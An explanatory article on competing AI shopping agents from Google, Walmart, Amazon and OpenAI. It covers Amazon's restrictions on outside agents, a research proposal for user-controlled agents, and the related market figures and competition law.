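Google announced its Universal Cart in May 2026. The cart holds products from different retailers and works across Google's services, including Search and Gemini, according to Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*. For example, it could hold an air fryer from Target and a baking dish from Wayfair. Shoppers can pay with Google Pay or move the cart to the retailer's own site, Noqta (2026) reported. Google planned to release the cart in the United States over the summer, first in Search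 and the Gemini app.

The retailer remains the "seller of record", according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Universal Commerce Protocol to Power AI Shopping and Native Checkout*. A shopper who uses Google to buy an air fryer from Target is therefore Target's customer, not Google's, and returns it to Target if it breaks. The checkout appears on Google's own pages by default, but Google lets some approved retailers display their own checkout inside a frame, for example if they offer complicated options or want their own branding.

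In March, Gap said it was making its clothes available to buy directly in Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). But when Google wrote its help page, which covers the United States, Canada and Australia, only selected merchants could offer checkout through the protocol. It is unclear what, if anything, retailers pay Google for these sales.

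### Walmart's assistant inside other chatbots

Walmart has offered its assistant, Sparky, on its website and in its app since 2025. After Instant Checkout did badly, Walmart put Sparky inside ChatGPT. A shopper who asks ChatGPT for an air fryer can open the Walmart app there, log in to a Walmart account and pay through Walmart. The cart also appears on Walmart's site, according to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026). Walmart released this to ChatGPT's paying subscribers in March 2026, planned to add Sparky to Gemini a month later, and was talking to Anthropic about Claude.

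In January, Walmart also became one of the first big retailers to adopt Google's protocol, which lets an agent complete the checkout, according to Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026). Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of these projects, told Axios in March that "shopping can start anywhere now". Walmart apparently accepts this as long as customers end up in a Walmart account.

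| | ChatGPT | Google | Walmart's Sparky | Alexa for Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent | OpenAI | Google | Walmart | Amazon |
| How the customer pays | At the retailer's checkout, in some cases with ChatGPT Wallet | With Google Pay or at the retailer's checkout | At Walmart's checkout | At Amazon's checkout |
| Who deals with the customer afterwards | The retailer | The retailer | Walmart | Amazon or the third-party seller |
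| What the retailer pays | No share of Wallet purchases for now | Unclear | Walmart's terms with OpenAI are unclear | Third-party sellers pay a commission, and ads cost extra |

The third row leaves out part of the customer relationship. Target gets the order and the delivery address either way, but the shopper chose the product while talking to ChatGPT or Gemini. So OpenAI or Google knows that the shopper has a small kitchen and nearly bought a different brand, while Target may know only that it sold an air fryer.

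### Amazon's assistant, its restrictions and AWS

Amazon wants shoppers to talk to its own assistant, so it has put the assistant in the search bar and restricted other companies' agents. eMarketer's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* argued in 2025, when the assistant was still Rufus, that such tools keep shoppers in Amazon's store and make them less likely to turn to outside agents.

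In May 2026, the week after it announced Alexa for Shopping, Amazon began selling the underlying technology to other retailers. The product, Agentic Shopping Assistant on AWS, includes starter code, a technical design and help from AWS's engineers. The retailer adds its own catalogue, rules and writing style. HomePage News' *Amazon Pitches ‘Alexa for Shopping’ to Other Retailers* (2026) describes the product as an alternative to services such as ChatGPT.

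The handbag brand Kate Spade was the first to use it. Its gift assistant, which launched on April 13, asks about the occasion, the recipient and their style, and suggests presents. It runs on Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Amazon said that other retailers could have an assistant running in about 60 days, although Kate Spade spent about two and a half months on testing alone.

Kate Spade's assistant also drew on the questions customers had asked Amazon's assistant and on the answers that worked. Amazon did not explain in its announcement what form this information took. It may have been only general advice about how people shop for gifts, but few customers would expect their chats with Amazon to help Kate Spade.

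Amazon's sales pitch is that retailers without their own assistant could come to depend on "general-purpose answer engines that don't serve their brand or customers". If many retailers built assistants on AWS, shoppers would have less reason to start in ChatGPT, and AWS would earn money from each assistant. A retailer may still hesitate, because it would be relying on a competitor's cloud business instead of OpenAI.

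Amazon also told retailers that conversations lead to a purchase 3.5 times as often as keyword searches do. It did not say whose shoppers it had counted, and much of the gap could exist because shoppers who start conversations are already more likely to buy. In the randomized trial at the cross-border retailer, a chatbot made customers only 22 percent more likely to buy.

### Jassy's case against outside agents

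On October 29, 2026, Jassy told analysts that few customers shop much through outside agents. He called the experience "still not great" and no easier than going straight to a shop. He argued that Amazon's assistant already has the customer's past orders, address and payment details. Constantin reported that Jassy expects to work with "horizontal agents", his term for assistants that shop across many stores. But Jassy believes Alexa for Shopping will be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon".

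His position had barely moved in a year. In October 2025, he complained that outside agents had no shopping history and often got prices and delivery dates wrong, according to CX Dive. Modern Retail reported in *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner with third-party AI* (2025) that he already expected to work with some of them eventually. By late November 2026, the talks with Meta had not produced a deal.

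Walmart's results support Jassy's view. Its customers could easily buy in ChatGPT, but most buyers preferred Walmart's site or bought more readily there. The products offered in the two places may have differed, but OpenAI is unlikely to have dropped a checkout that was selling well.

He also seems to be right that the sums are small. Zuckerberg said in October that more than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it and that the average purchase is over $200. With 10 million users, that is at least 2.5 million shoppers. If each had made one $200 purchase, the total would be $500 million, or about 0.3 percent of what Amazon's retail business takes in in an average quarter. But Muse was less than two months old, and some people may have made several purchases.

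Jassy's complaint about the quality of outside shopping agents is partly circular. An agent has no shopping history when Amazon won't let it into the customer's account, and it may get a price wrong because Amazon won't supply the current one. Walmart's app in ChatGPT has access to the customer's account and Walmart's own prices, so those faults come from the lack of an agreement rather than from outside agents as such. Jassy's argument does apply to agents that have to navigate a store without the retailer's help.

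### Why a shopper might want someone else's agent

If Target cuts the price of an air fryer to $75 while Amazon still charges $90, Alexa for Shopping generally won't mention Target's offer, because Amazon shows other shops' products only when it doesn't sell them itself. An agent that works across shops could recommend whichever shop is cheaper, but it can recommend Amazon on price only if it has access to Amazon's price. Blocking such agents can therefore lose Amazon a sale it would have won.

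Letting rival shopping agents onto its site would cost Amazon some of its advertising income, which Rijo puts at $78 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Blocking them is therefore attractive as long as most shoppers come to Amazon anyway.

To illustrate how many customers would have to come, suppose Amazon earns a hypothetical $7.20 commission on each air fryer and another $3.60 from ads while the customer browses.

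| Amazon's choice | Income per shopper who wants to use an outside agent |
|---|---|
| Let the agent in | $7.20 |
| Let it in, and charge its maker $1.80 per sale | $9.00 |
| Block it | $10.80 if the shopper comes to Amazon anyway, $0 if not |

Blocking agents earns Amazon more than free access if over two thirds of these shoppers come to Amazon anyway (7.20 ÷ 10.80). If Amazon could charge the agent's maker $1.80, blocking would earn more only if over 83 percent came. This may be why Jassy blocks agents and keeps talking about a "fair exchange of value". The calculation leaves out habit, which could matter more. A shopper who buys one air fryer from Target through an agent may let the agent choose the next ten products too.

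Advertising is a much smaller part of Walmart's business than of Amazon's. Walmart therefore risks less by working with outside agents, and its openness to them doesn't show that Amazon is making a mistake.

Justin Post, who covers Amazon for Bank of America, expected in May that Alexa for Shopping would benefit as more people used it, according to the Miami Herald. In October he was among the analysts who regarded Muse as a test for Amazon, Constantin reported.

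### A proposal for agents that work for the user

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that a platform that recommends products also decides which products and what evidence the user gets to consider, and that better rankings do not change this. They want a personal agent to choose the sources instead, under rules the user can inspect and change.

Their example is someone looking for a quiet vegetarian dinner in Tokyo after 9 p.m. The agent asks a booking service only whether a table is free, a local friend only about the atmosphere, and a vegetarian community only about the food. It records what it told each one and reports any disagreement. Such an agent could ask Amazon and Target for the price of the air fryer without telling either one the most the shopper would pay.

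Yuan and colleagues write the agent's task as a sum to maximise, which in words is

expected value of the recommendation − a × cost − b × loss of privacy − c × delay − d × risk of unreliable evidence

where a, b, c and d are weights for how much each drawback matters. Asking one more source is worthwhile only if it improves the recommendation by more than it adds to the drawbacks. For a cheap or urgent purchase it often won't, and the researchers accept that people may then do better with a single platform.

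They tested part of the idea on 200 difficult restaurant requests based on data from the review site Yelp. Each request had ten candidate restaurants. Only one was correct, and the others included highly rated restaurants that broke one of the user's conditions. The table shows the share of requests for which the correct restaurant ranked in the top three. The exposure score measures how much the agent revealed about the user.

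| Method | Correct restaurant in top three | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking from the platform's basic data | 23% | – |
| Language model using only the platform's information | 67.5% | – |
| Language model using all five sources, told everything | 69% | 68.2 |
| Language model using three chosen sources, told only what they needed | 74% | 8.8 |

The low score in the first row makes the other results look better than they are. The basic ranking did worse than chance, since picking three of the ten restaurants at random would include the correct one 30 percent of the time. This is presumably because the researchers had filled the list with tempting wrong answers. By far the largest gain came from adding a language model to the platform's own information, which Amazon has already done in its store.

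Using three chosen sources instead of all five added only 2.5 to 3.5 points, or five to seven requests out of 200, depending on how much the agent told the sources. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating such small differences as reliable, and the sources were simulated friends and businesses. The fall in exposure is more impressive, because the agent revealed far less about the user without making worse recommendations. But the researchers chose the weights in the exposure score themselves.

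They also point out a weakness in the case for outside agents: a user-facing agent may still belong to a company with its own interests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse all belong to such companies, and two of the owners, Google and Meta, earn most of their money from ads. A shopper who leaves Alexa for Shopping for one of these agents gets more shops to choose from, but not necessarily an agent that puts the shopper first. Yuan and colleagues propose letting users move their rules and preferences from one provider to another, which none of the big assistants is known to offer for shopping.

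### How much shopping starts with an AI assistant

The available figures give only a rough idea of how many people shop with AI. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but most of what they do isn't shopping. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, cited by Bizibl, 25 percent of consumers had used generative AI tools to shop and another 31 percent planned to. The 25 percent would include people who had asked Rufus about a product only once.

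The software company Salesforce estimated that AI influenced $272 billion of global retail sales in the 2025 holiday season, or 20 percent of the total, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Those figures imply total sales of $1.36 trillion, which is far too low for all retail worldwide, so the estimate probably covers only online sales. "Influenced" is also a broad term that could include a retailer's own recommendations to people already on its site.

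*Universal Commerce Protocol*, a Google slide deck (Handa, 2026), cites forecasts by Bain and Morgan Stanley that agents could handle 10 to 25 percent of US online shopping by 2030. Amazon could probably keep its store closed to outside agents and lose little if the share is 10 percent, but at 25 percent it would be turning away that much of the market unless most of those shoppers used Amazon's own agent.

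### Competition law

Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon was keeping Comet out to promote Amazon's own AI tools. This resembles a competition complaint, but the lawsuit began over computer access, and the appeals court did not decide whether Amazon's policy harms competition.

US antitrust law seldom forces even a dominant company to deal with a rival. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that stopped selling a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour after years of doing so. Amazon has no such history of cooperation with Muse or Comet, so Meta or Perplexity would find it hard to rely on that case.

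One could also argue that the restrictions help Amazon protect a monopoly. In 2023, the FTC and a group of states accused Amazon of illegally maintaining one, partly by penalising sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. Amazon disputes this. The complaint predates these shopping agents, but an agent that compares every shop would make lower prices elsewhere easier to find, so the FTC has a reason to care whether Amazon allows such agents on its site.

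European law goes further. The Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Amazon's marketplace since 2024, requires Amazon to give customers, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data those customers generate there. A customer in Germany could plausibly use this rule to let an agent read their past orders, but it doesn't clearly oblige Amazon to accept an order from the agent.
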